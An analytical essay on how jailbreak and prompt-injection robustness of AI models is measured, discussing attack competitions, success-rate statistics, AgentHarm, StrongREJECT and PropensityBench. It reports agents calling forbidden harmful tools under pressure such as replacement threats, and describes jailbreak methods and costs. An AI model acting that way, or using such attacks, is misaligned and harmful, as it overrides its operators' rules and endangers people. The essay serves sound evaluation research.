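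Programs, language models or both judged the attempts. Participants could appeal the result, eventually to a human. The automatic judges made some odd mistakes. In a scenario where the agent was forbidden to speak French, one participant passed by getting it to repeat "week-end" 100 times.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly 3.4 percent. The paper also gives an average success rate of 12.7 percent per user session. That rate was 27.1 percent for attacks using planted instructions and 5.7 percent for attacks in direct conversation. Claude models were the most robust, but participants repeatedly got every model to break its rules on every behaviour they targeted.

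OpenAI's o3 was added late, which the researchers say may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. Participants had had weeks to practise by then, so o3 probably faced better attackers than the other models did at first.

### Attacks that have already worked

The researchers then built a benchmark from the successful attacks. They filtered the attacks with a stricter judge and took up to five for each combination of scenario and model, which gave them 4,700 of a possible 4,840. They ran these on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

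This way of choosing attacks can make the added models look safer than they are. Suppose all models are equally vulnerable, and any attack has a 10 percent chance of working on each model, regardless of whether it works on the others. A researcher collects attacks that worked on model A and repeats them on A and on a new model, B. If A always responds the same way, all of the attacks work on it again, but only about 10 percent work on B.

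Collecting attacks from more models makes the difference smaller. If equal numbers come from A and three other models, the success rate is 32.5 percent on A and 10 percent on B. With 22 source models, as in the competition, it is about 14 percent on A and still 10 percent on B. Models added later tend to be more capable, so even this small difference could make it look as if capability protects against attacks.

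The advantage can be larger when an attacker needs only one success. The benchmark has about 107 attacks per scenario, and about five of them had worked on any given competition model. An attacker who tries nearly all 107 on that model will almost certainly include those five. Against a model that wasn't in the competition, every attack has to transfer from another model.

In this case, many attacks did transfer between models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on others, and attacks also transferred well between related models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The competition included earlier Gemini models and o3, so Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were both related to models in it. A new model unrelated to any in the competition would have had a bigger advantage.

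The selection of attacks may still affect one of the paper's main examples. The paper points out that o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capability but very different attack success rates, and takes this as a sign that capability matters little. But o4-mini faced only attacks transferred from other models, while o3-mini was probably in the competition and so faced some attacks that had already worked on it. This could explain part of the difference in their success rates.

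The same problem arises when researchers test new models with old attacks. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from Gray Swan's competitions now succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But when they let Argon develop new attacks against itself, it succeeded in 13 percent of scenarios within 150 tries and 34 percent within 320. The scenarios differed, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but old attacks are a poor guide to how a model will withstand new ones, and a low success rate on them does not show that prompt injection is nearly solved.

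A researcher who has only a fixed set of attacks can reduce the bias by scoring each model on attacks discovered on other developers' models, so that no model faces attacks found on itself or its close relatives. Spending the same effort developing new attacks against each model would be better, but more expensive. Keeping the effort equal also means giving the attacker the same chance to reuse earlier successes on each model. Argon succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65 percent of scenarios when it started from scratch each time, and in 95 percent when it could reuse what had worked in earlier scenarios.

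### One query or a hundred

With one query per behaviour, attacks from the competition benchmark got the 19 models to break their rules on 20 to 60 percent of behaviours. The figure was close to 100 percent for most models with 10 queries, and for nearly all of them with 100.

The number of queries therefore strongly affects any correlation with capability. If each query has a 20 percent chance of success against one model and a 60 percent chance against another, the 40-point difference shrinks to about 11 points after 10 queries and practically vanishes after 100, because of the ceiling effect described earlier. The one-query results are much more useful for comparing these models.

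More queries can also change which of two models looks safer. Suppose each query has an independent 10 percent chance of success against model X in every scenario. Against model Y, every query succeeds in a tenth of scenarios and none succeeds in the rest. With one query, the attack success rate is 10 percent for both models. With 10 queries, it rises to 65 percent for X and stays at 10 percent for Y.

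Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, without disguising them. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study that also allowed about 50 tries reported 88 percent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods and less than 60 percent for many of the others. The studies used different judges, but the number of tries seems to have mattered about as much as the sophistication of the attack.

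Developers have begun to report both kinds of result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the share of individual attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. Attempts to get help with cyberattacks or influence operations rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated attacker succeeded at least once in most scenarios. For biology and chemistry, it did so in fewer than half. A reader who saw only the success rate per attempt would miss most of that contrast.

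Some researchers use repetition to make the standard stricter instead. *The Great Pretender* (2026) tests whether a jailbreak keeps working across several evaluations. An attack that works 80 percent of the time has an 80 percent chance of passing one evaluation but only an 11 percent chance of passing ten in a row. Success rates from studies with different numbers of evaluations therefore can't be compared on the same plot.

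### What an R² of 0.097 means

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that helped run the 2025 competition, used the results to examine whether more capable models are more robust. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, plots robustness to the selected attacks against GPQA scores and reports an *R*² of 0.097, which it describes as "minimal correlation".

*R*² doesn't show whether a correlation is positive or negative. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said in *State of Jailbreaks* that the same plot showed a "positive trend" and that more capable models "tend to be a bit better". The correlation between capability and robustness is therefore √0.097, or about 0.31, and the correlation between capability and attack success is about −0.31.

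*R*² makes this relationship sound weaker than *r* does. GPQA scores account for only about 10 percent of the variance in robustness, so they predict a particular model's robustness poorly. But with a correlation of 0.31, we would still expect a model one standard deviation above average in capability to be about a third of a standard deviation above average in robustness, which could reasonably be called minimal but not zero.

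The competition paper reports a "non-negligible negative correlation" between capability and attack success, but then uses pairs of models such as o3-mini and o4-mini to argue that there is little or no consistent relationship. A few exceptions are expected with a correlation of this size, so these pairs are weak evidence against a general trend.

The institute concludes that more capable models do not reliably have better safeguards, and that the developer's effort matters more. It adds that capability could sometimes make attacks easier, because a strong model may understand a language or code that a weaker model monitoring the conversation does not. Davies contrasts the small trend in the plot with the finding that one model took experts 40 times as long to jailbreak as another, which he attributes to company investment. But time spent and the share of attacks that succeed are different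 scales, so the comparison cannot show how many times more important investment is than capability.

Dziemian and colleagues also found only a weak link between capability and robustness in the later competition with 13 models. The two results are not fully independent, because both competitions ran on Gray Swan's platform and included models from some of the same developers.

The choice of attacks could have strengthened the 2025 correlation. If the plot includes attacks on the same models they were developed against, capable newcomers such as Gemini 2.5 Pro had an advantage. The competition paper describes the plotted rates as transfer success, so the plot may already exclude those attacks. Even then, all the attacks came from people working in the spring of 2025, and a stronger attacker who adapted to each model might have produced a different slope.

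## Scoring propensity and ability separately

A success rate alone cannot separate propensity from ability, however well a researcher chooses the attacks. The researcher can separate the two by also recording which tasks the model refused. If a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful tasks and completes 24, it attempted 40, so its propensity is 0.4 and its ability is 24/40, or 0.6. If it refuses only 20 and still completes 24, its propensity is 0.8 and its ability is 24/80, or 0.3.

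### Refusal, attempt and completion

StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden questions with a scoring method, was an early attempt to score propensity and ability separately for chatbots. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) designed it in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* because many studies counted even useless answers as successful jailbreaks. A second language model records whether the answer is a refusal (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The method then rescales these ratings to run from 0 to 1.

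score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

If an answer does not refuse and is rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, it scores (0.5 + 0.75) / 2, or about 0.63. A refusal scores 0, and so does a nonsensical answer from a model that complies. Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Searching for refusal phrases overstated the success of jailbreaks by an average of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the StrongREJECT rubric overstated it by 0.01.

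The final score still multiplies willingness by quality, so it has the same weakness as an attack success rate. But if a study also publishes the two scores separately, readers can analyze each on its own.

Scoring agents requires another stage, because an agent can start a harmful task and fail. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open-source language models, describes a test with three judges. The first labels each run as a full refusal, a partial refusal or no refusal. The second rates the harm from 0 to 3. The third records what the agent did and labels failed attempts separately from completed actions, which is useful for studying propensity. The reported attack success rate still combines some of this information, since it counts a run if the harm rating is at least 2 or the agent completed an unsafe action.

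It can be hard to tell which stage a run reached. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the agent both called the harmful tool and refused in 5 to 28 percent of the attacks that one benchmark scored as successful. The paper adds a "committed" success rate that excludes these runs. This rate is closer to propensity, but the original rate is better for measuring damage, because a refusal does not help the victim if the tool has already sent the money.

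A keyword search can also count "I can't open that file" as a refusal, along with "I can't help with that". *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) avoids this by counting a safety refusal only when the model objects to the request as harmful, illegal, dangerous, unethical or disallowed. This matters most for weak models, which can't do as many tasks and would otherwise be scored as cautious for saying so.

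Refusals can distort capability scores too. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, counts refused runs as failures on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, though it also reports the refusal rate. A model that refuses 20 percent of the challenges and solves 70 percent of the rest would score 56 percent. If a researcher used such scores to measure capability, models that refuse often would look both less capable and less susceptible. That alone could produce a positive correlation between capability and susceptibility.

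### Harmless tasks of equal difficulty

Staged scoring reveals little about the ability of a model that refuses nearly everything. If it refuses 95 of 100 tasks, the researcher has only five attempts from which to judge its ability. A harmless version of each task lets the researcher test whether the model could have done the harmful one.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 harmful tasks in categories such as fraud and harassment, along with a harmless rewrite of each on the same topic. In one pair, the harmful task is to order a forged passport and the harmless one is to report a lost passport to a consulate. All the tools are simulated. A rubric gives partial credit for the steps the agent completes, and the harm score is the average over the harmful tasks. A separate judge checks every message for a refusal.

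Models almost never refused the harmless tasks, so their scores on those tasks are a reasonable measure of ability. One estimate of propensity is the share of harmful tasks that the model did not refuse. Another is its harm score divided by its score on the harmless tasks. The table shows both as percentages, for plain requests and for requests with a standard jailbreak added.

| Model and request | Harm score | Harm score ÷ harmless score | Tasks not refused |
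|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 48.4 | 54 | 51 |
| GPT-4o, jailbreak | 72.7 | 81 | 86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain | 13.5 | 16 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, jailbreak | 68.7 | 84 | 83 |

The two estimates never differ by more than 6 points, which is encouraging because only one of them relies on a judge to spot refusals. The jailbreak seems to have changed the models' willingness much more than their ability. The jailbroken Claude scored 81.9 percent on the harmful tasks it did not refuse and 82 percent on the harmless ones.

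Separate scores can change which model looks safer. With the jailbreak, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a harm score of 56.1 percent, well below GPT-4o and Claude. But it refused only 3.5 percent of the harmful tasks, while GPT-4o refused 13.6 percent and Claude 16.7 percent. Gemini therefore looks the hardest of the three to misuse by harm score and the easiest by refusals. (A technical fault made Andriushchenko and colleagues drop about 16 percent of the tasks for Gemini, so the three models did not face exactly the same set.)

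Reluctance can also look like inability. When asked to write a post encouraging self-harm, GPT-4o sometimes wrote one discouraging it. Under a rubric, this counts as a poorly completed task, although the model could easily have written the requested post.

The harmless task has to be as hard as the harmful one. If a model attempts 40 percent of harmful tasks and completes 60 percent of those, its success rate is 24 percent. If it completes 80 percent of the harmless tasks because they are easier, dividing 24 by 80 gives a propensity of 0.30 instead of 0.40. An error of the same proportion for every model would not affect their ranking. But if the extra difficulty lowers weak models' completion rates proportionally more, the method will underestimate their propensity more, and the floor effect will return in a milder form.

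Researchers still use AgentHarm. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports refusals and scores on unrefused tasks separately, for both the harmful and harmless versions. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) also uses the harm score and the refusal check. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show that a less capable model can look safest when a comparison relies on the harm score alone. They calculated a safety score for each of 18 models by subtracting its harm score from 1. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score, 0.89, and the second-lowest GPQA score.

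That result could reflect refusals or a lack of ability. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 models often struggled to write valid tool calls, but that the largest of them also refused 88.3 percent of the harmful tasks. A weak model doesn't always get a high safety score. Mistral Nemo had the lowest GPQA score of the 18 models and a safety score of only 0.35.

AgentHarm seems to measure something besides general knowledge. Across 19 models, Wang, Han and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between its safety scores and safety on jailbroken StrongREJECT questions, after adjusting for MMLU and GPQA. Answering those questions takes no skill with tools, so a shared propensity is a plausible explanation. The strength of the link is very uncertain, since the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

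### Refusal-free reference models

Another way to measure ability is to give the harmful tasks to a model that does not refuse them. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8×7B trained to drop its safety behaviour. Because Dolphin answered harmful requests even without a jailbreak, any difference in the quality of its answers had to come from the jailbreak's effect on its ability.

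The jailbreaks that were best at stopping ordinary models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. An attack can therefore both raise propensity and lower ability. The AgentHarm jailbreak reduced ability only a little. Because the effect varies between attacks, researchers need to measure ability with the attack in place.

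Researchers can use Dolphin to measure how a jailbreak affects ability, but not to measure GPT-4o's ability. To compare models, they would need a refusal-free version of each one. If attacks succeed on 24 percent of tasks for the ordinary version and 60 percent for the refusal-free version, the estimated propensity is 24 / 60, or 0.40.

This assumes that removing the refusals changed nothing else. If the process also reduced the model's ability by a tenth, the refusal-free version would succeed on 54 percent of tasks and the estimate would rise to 0.44. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a study of how extra training can make models misbehave, includes a check that would help here. The study compares each retrained model with the original on ordinary benchmarks and flags any whose capability score has dropped by more than 5 percentage points.

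Outsiders can remove refusals from open models but not from closed ones, so a study that covers both needs the developers' help. But even a few refusal-free models would be useful, because researchers can use them to test whether the harmless tasks are fair substitutes for the harmful ones. If a refusal-free model does equally well on both versions of a task, the versions are equally hard, at least for that model.

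### Counting only the tasks a model can do

Researchers can calculate a model's propensity from only the harmful tasks whose harmless versions it completes. This removes inability from the score, but it leaves each model with a different set of tasks.

Suppose a test has 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and each model is scored only on the tasks it can do. A weak model and a strong model both go along with 60 percent of the easy tasks and 20 percent of the hard ones, perhaps because the hard ones are more obviously criminal. The weak model can do only the easy tasks, so it scores 60 percent. The strong model can do all 200, so it scores 40 percent. The strong model looks more resistant, although both comply at the same rate on each kind of task. If both models were more willing to do the hard tasks than the easy ones, the strong model would look more susceptible instead.

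Comparing models on the same items fixes this. On the 100 tasks that both models can do, both score 60 percent. However, the comparison includes only tasks that the weakest model can do, so the result applies only to those easy tasks. Scoring attempts instead of completions would let the researcher keep the hard tasks too, as long as the weak model gets far enough for its attempt to be recognizable.

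Wang, Han and colleagues tested every model for prompt injection on the same 300 items, but the share of usable outputs ranged from 38.7 to 100 percent, so the number of items scored still differed between models. They therefore calculated bounds on each model's robustness, counting every unusable output as a successful attack for the lower bound and as a safe response for the upper bound. If the model with 38.7 percent usable outputs had resisted the attack in 80 percent of those outputs, its robustness across all 300 items could be anywhere from 31 to 92 percent.

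### PropensityBench

If a harmful act is easy enough for even weak models, a model's score no longer depends on its ability to carry out the act. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used deliberately easy questions for the same reason. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to agents by reducing the harmful act to a single tool call.

Each scenario gives an agent a role in an imaginary workplace, a task and a set of simulated tools. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an AI copying itself or acquiring resources. One tool completes the task safely and another harmfully. The instructions explain that both achieve the same result, forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool then fails every time, with an error the agent did not cause and cannot fix.

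The agent next receives up to 12 messages that put it under growing pressure, for example from a deadline or a threat to replace it. It has up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 12 after each one, for a maximum of 156. A single call to the harmful tool ends the run and counts as a harmful choice. The propensity score is the percentage of runs that include such a call, averaged over the four subject areas.

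Sehwag and colleagues tested 12 models on 979 scenarios, each with six kinds of pressure, for 5,874 tasks in total. Under pressure, the scores ranged from 10.5 percent for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and averaged 46.9 percent. Without pressure, the average was 18.6 percent.

They then compared the scores with ratings from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The correlation between a model's rating and its safety, defined as 100 minus the propensity score, was about 0.10. The plot's caption seems to describe a correlation with propensity itself, which would reverse the sign, but this makes little difference when the figure is so close to zero. They conclude that general capability is "largely decoupled" from safety.

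The evidence that capability and safety are unrelated is thin. With 12 models, the 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so more capable models could be considerably safer or considerably less safe. That interval doesn't account for the four OpenAI models and three Gemini models being related. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest capability ratings and the worst safety score, which refutes the claim that a capable model is bound to be safe, but one model can't show that the two are unrelated in general.

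The design handles the floor effect fairly well, because calling the harmful tool requires no inputs and even weak models can do it. The small Qwen 3 8B called it most often without pressure, in 57.8 percent of runs. Llama 3.1 8B, the safest model in Wang, Han and colleagues' AgentHarm results, used the harmful tool in 66.5 percent of runs under pressure. Its AgentHarm result may reflect a lack of skill, though it may also refuse openly criminal requests more readily than it resists pressure at work.

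Ability might still affect the PropensityBench scores, in the opposite direction. An agent has to gather information before it can use the safe tool, but it can call the harmful one straight away. A weak model that gets stuck may turn to the harmful tool sooner. Sehwag and colleagues include a competency score for tool use in the benchmark, which researchers could use to test this.

The correlation also depends on the test conditions, because the ranking of the 12 models changes with them. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the third-lowest score without pressure (3.7 percent) and the second-highest under pressure (77.8 percent). When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocent names but kept the warnings, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent.

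In PropensityBench, the model is under pressure to finish an ordinary job and chooses the harmful way of doing it itself, without anyone trying to misuse it. A model could resist this pressure and still follow instructions planted in an email, so PropensityBench's correlation of 0.10 is only indirect evidence about misuse.

### Latent trait models

Easy tasks and matched tasks control for difficulty through the design of the test. A latent trait model does it statistically, by estimating a hidden trait for each AI model along with the difficulty of each item. Its most common form in item response theory is the two-parameter logistic curve:

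P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the AI model's level on the trait, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates models just above its difficulty from those just below. When *θ* equals *b*, the chance of success is 50 percent. When *θ* is one unit above *b*, the chance is 82 percent if *a* is 1.5 and 62 percent if *a* is 0.5.

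Because the curve accounts for item difficulty, models can be tested on different items, as long as they share enough items to put their traits on the same scale.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that this curve suits capabilities better than propensities, because too much of a propensity can be as bad as too little. An investor can fail by being reckless or by being too timid. They therefore give each item a band, from *l* to *u*, in which the trait should lie. Writing *σ*(*x*) for 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), their two-sided curve is

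P(success) = *A* × *σ*(*a*′(*θ* − *l*)) × *σ*(*a*′(*u* − *θ*))

The first *σ* is small when the model has too little of the trait, and the second is small when it has too much. With *r* as half the width of the band, the other two quantities are

*a*′ = *a* + e^(1/*r*) − 1

*A* = 1 / *σ*(*a*′*r*)²

*A* makes the chance of success 100 percent in the middle of the band. Replacing *a* with *a*′ makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance near 50 percent at the edges. For a band from −2 to 4 with *a* = 1, the chance is 100 percent at the midpoint of 1, about 52 percent at −2 and about 20 percent at −3. If *u* is infinite, the curve becomes the ordinary one-sided curve.

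The one-sided curve is probably enough for attack success, since being more willing should not make a model less likely to do the harmful task. The band would be more useful for requests where a good answer gives some help but not too much.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the two-sided curve on four traits: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a tendency to answer questions without knowing the answer. For each trait, they gave 12 models about 250 easy multiple-choice questions, with system prompts that pushed the models towards one end of the trait or the other in seven steps. In most cases, the estimated trait had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the level set by the prompt. Exceptions included one Nemotron model that barely responded to prompts about introversion (0.12).

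They also asked whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They first gave a prediction program ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities, then added ratings of the propensities each question called for. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

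On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable, adding the tendency to answer without knowing raised the average AUROC by just under 0.02. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensities raised it by 0.019 when the program predicted results on a benchmark it had not seen (*p* = 0.0068), with gains for 10 of the 12 models. The gain was only 0.0015 (*p* = 0.38) when the program had already seen questions from the same benchmarks.

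Adding propensity therefore improved prediction slightly, mainly on unfamiliar benchmarks. The result does not show that a model's measured propensity would predict its behaviour under attack, because the added information described the questions and none of the four traits is a willingness to help with misuse.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the approach to 28 propensities, including conformity, agreeableness and Machiavellianism. GPT-4o wrote the 8,376 items, most of which place the reader in a risky situation and offer three choices. Each item came with an intended band on a scale from −3 to 3. GPT-5.1 then judged each item's band without seeing the intended one. Both ends of its band matched the intended band exactly for 30.5 percent of items and were within one level for 83.2 percent.

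Romero and colleagues did not use the battery to estimate any AI system's propensities. The agreement between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 shows that the items are fairly consistent with their rubrics, but not that the bands are correct. Every intended band also extends to one end of the scale, so the items provide little test of the two-sided part of the curve. To study misuse, researchers would still need to write items about harmful requests.

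### A model with two traits

A latent trait model of attacks could use one trait for going along and another for completing the task. For AI model *i* and harmful task *j*, a simple version would be

*p*ᵢⱼ = *σ*(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

*q*ᵢⱼ = *σ*(*c*ⱼ(*φ*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ))

The probability *p* that a model attempts a task depends on the model's willingness *θ* and the task's tendency to prompt refusal, *b*. The probability *q* that an attempt succeeds depends on the model's skill *φ* and the task's difficulty *d*. The slopes *a* and *c* are discriminations, as before. A run ends in refusal with probability 1 − *p*, in a failed attempt with probability *p*(1 − *q*), and in completion with probability *pq*.

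Take a task with *b* = 1, *d* = 0 and both slopes equal to 1.

| Model | Willingness *θ* | Skill *φ* | Refusal | Failed attempt | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | −1 | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Strong | 0 | 2 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

The strong model is less willing, but it completes the task almost twice as often. Fitting the curves to completion rates from many tasks could give separate estimates of the two traits, but those estimates would depend heavily on the curves having exactly the right shape.

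Labeling each response as a refusal, a failed attempt or a completion provides much better evidence, because refusals measure willingness and the results of attempts measure skill. But if models tend to go along with tasks they find easy, their attempts will overstate their skill. Harmless versions of the tasks help correct this bias, since models attempt nearly all of them. The researcher can give both versions the same *c* and *d*, and check this assumption using models that don't refuse.

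Wang, Gao and colleagues found in tests of poisoned tools that agents rarely refuse planted instructions outright. Refusal labels are therefore much less informative for these attacks, and most of the evidence about skill has to come from the harmless versions.

A single willingness trait may also be too simple. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 AI models on 398 items from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. They hid a fifth of the responses and measured how well different latent trait models predicted them. With one trait, a two-parameter model had an error of 0.470, and the best model had an error of 0.322. The error fell to 0.287 with two traits, and to 0.258 with separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

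Some of this may come from ability as well as from different kinds of willingness. A model that cannot remember a song's lyrics can pass a copyright item without refusing. Stewart and colleagues' data record only whether each response passed, so they cannot be used to separate the two explanations. A study with stage labels could separate them, and could also give each kind of request its own willingness trait if a single trait proved inadequate.

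The researcher could then correlate general capability with *θ* instead of with the attack success rate. The estimates of *θ* contain errors, so it is safer to estimate the link with capability in the same model that estimates *θ* than to treat the estimates as known scores and correlate them with capability afterwards.

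## Comparing models that share a developer or a training recipe

The developer and the release date can both confound the relationship between a model's capability and its willingness to help with misuse, even if that willingness is measured perfectly. A company that builds more capable models may also spend more on safeguards, and newer models benefit from progress in both capabilities and safeguards. Comparing models from the same developer and period can reduce this confounding.

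### Three developers

Three imaginary companies each have three models. Ash spends little on safeguards, Birch spends more and Cedar spends the most.

| Developer | Capability of its models (% correct) | Attack success rates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40, 50, 60 | 40, 44, 48 |
| Birch | 55, 65, 75 | 24, 28, 32 |
| Cedar | 70, 80, 90 | 8, 12, 16 |

Across all nine models, the correlation between capability and attack success is −0.67, and attack success is about six points lower for every ten additional points of capability. Within each company, the correlation is +1, and attack success is four points higher for every ten additional points. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

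The overall slope is a weighted average of the slope between companies and the slope within them. Attack success falls by 1.07 points per point of capability across the three companies' averages, but rises by 0.40 within companies. Differences between companies make up 69 percent of the variation in capability, so the overall slope is 0.69 × (−1.07) + 0.31 × 0.40, or about −0.6.

The result therefore depends heavily on which models a researcher includes. Testing only each company's best model would give a correlation of −1, while testing all of Birch's models would give +1. The first result might help a customer choose between companies, but Cedar's engineers need the second before they build a bigger model.

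### Separate intercepts for developers and periods

The standard adjustment is a regression in which every developer and every release period has its own intercept:

log-odds of attack success = developer intercept + period intercept + *β* × capability + error

The developer intercept absorbs anything that affects all of a company's models equally, such as a permanently larger safeguards team. The period intercept absorbs changes that affect every company at once, such as a new defence that they all adopt. *β* is then the change in log-odds per point of capability among models from the same developer, after allowing for the period.

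Without the periods, the researcher can calculate *β* by subtracting each company's averages from its own models' scores and fitting a single line to the results. In the example, with percentages instead of log-odds, each company's models end up at −10, 0 and 10 for capability and −4, 0 and 4 for attack success, so the slope is 0.4.

Adding the periods can make *β* impossible to estimate. Suppose each company released one of its models per year, from weakest to strongest. Every company would then gain ten points of capability and four points of attack success each year, and the regression could not separate the effect of capability from the effect of time. Estimating *β* requires companies that progress at different speeds, or that release a stronger and a weaker model in the same period.

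OpenAI did the latter in November 2026 with its flagship GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Gray Swan's tracker, a single jailbreak attempt for help with chemical weapons had a 1.4 percent chance of succeeding against Astra and a 2.3 percent chance against Sol. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9 and 3.3 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which the tracker added a day later, was at 5.7 percent for chemical weapons and 6.2 percent for biological weapons. The gaps between Neon and the OpenAI models were roughly four to eight times as large as the gaps between Astra and Sol. Astra's small advantage over Sol fits the idea that more capable models are harder to jailbreak, but one pair is very little evidence.

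A developer with only one model in the sample also contributes nothing to *β*, so the regression would exclude six of the 13 models in the 2026 prompt injection competition. The remaining models differ less in capability than the full sample, so noise in the capability scores distorts the estimate of *β* more.

### What the intercepts cannot remove

An intercept for Cedar does not adjust for differences between Cedar's models. If Cedar put its best safety filter only on its largest model, attacks on that model would succeed less often, and the regression's estimate of capability's effect would include the filter's effect. This scenario is realistic, since the UK AI Security Institute says that robustness depends partly on which systems companies choose to protect with their most advanced safeguards.

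Even a single model can have very different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of Astra built on the same underlying model. With the separate biology filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with full production safeguards refused throughout. All of these versions would have the same developer and release period in the regression, and practically the same capability. (The test measured refusals, so it does not show how well the updated version would resist a determined jailbreaker.)

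A model's behaviour can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts. Most results stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 percent. A study that tests its models over several weeks should therefore record the date of each test as well as each model's release date.

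Adding a measure of safeguards to the regression would help if safeguards differed for reasons unrelated to capability. But companies sometimes strengthen safeguards because a model has become more capable, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Holding safeguards fixed would remove the effect of this strengthening from *β*, which is appropriate for a study of what capability does by itself but not for a forecast of how robust the next release will be.

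### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards by trying to break them. It measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests. The table combines figures from the institute's trends report and Davies's talk.

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
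| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, by type of request | 10 minutes (other harms) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |

The two systems in the first row faced the same kind of biological misuse test, and the finished attacks worked about equally well on both. The expert found and applied a publicly known vulnerability to attack the earlier system, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one.

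Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are especially hard to protect. Users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer cannot patch a copy it no longer controls. The institute bypassed the safeguards on such models about as quickly as those on the less well defended closed models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also did worst in Gray Swan's tests of agents.

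Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". The 10 minutes for the earlier system exclude the work of discovering the public vulnerability, so the 40-fold difference partly reflects what other attackers had already published. Better tools can also shorten the time without any change in the model. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so seven hours of an expert's time in 2025 may not be comparable to seven hours now.

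### Is it investment or capability?

The institute has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on their defences, so its view that a developer's effort matters more than capability is an informed judgement. But its published comparisons don't include a measure of that effort, such as spending or staff time, so the claim is hard for outsiders to check.

The comparison of two systems released six months apart is weak evidence because it covers only one pair, and the later system was probably more capable as well as better defended.

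Comparing different requests to one model gives much better evidence, because the model's general capability, developer and release date are the same. Getting the model to assist with biological misuse still took about 30 times as long as getting it to assist with other harms. Extra safeguards for biology can explain that difference, but general capability cannot. Investment in safeguards may not be the whole explanation, though. The institute notes that a category with few harmless uses is easier to block without disrupting ordinary users.

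In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared companies under the same conditions. In July 2026, they tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 designed with expert guidance on four flagship models. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75 percent of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

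| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. All four models were near the frontier, so differences in capability alone are unlikely to explain the gap. But the companies may differ in skill and priorities as well as investment, and four models are too few to separate the effects of these factors. The zeros also apply only to fixed attacks, because Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the model's responses.

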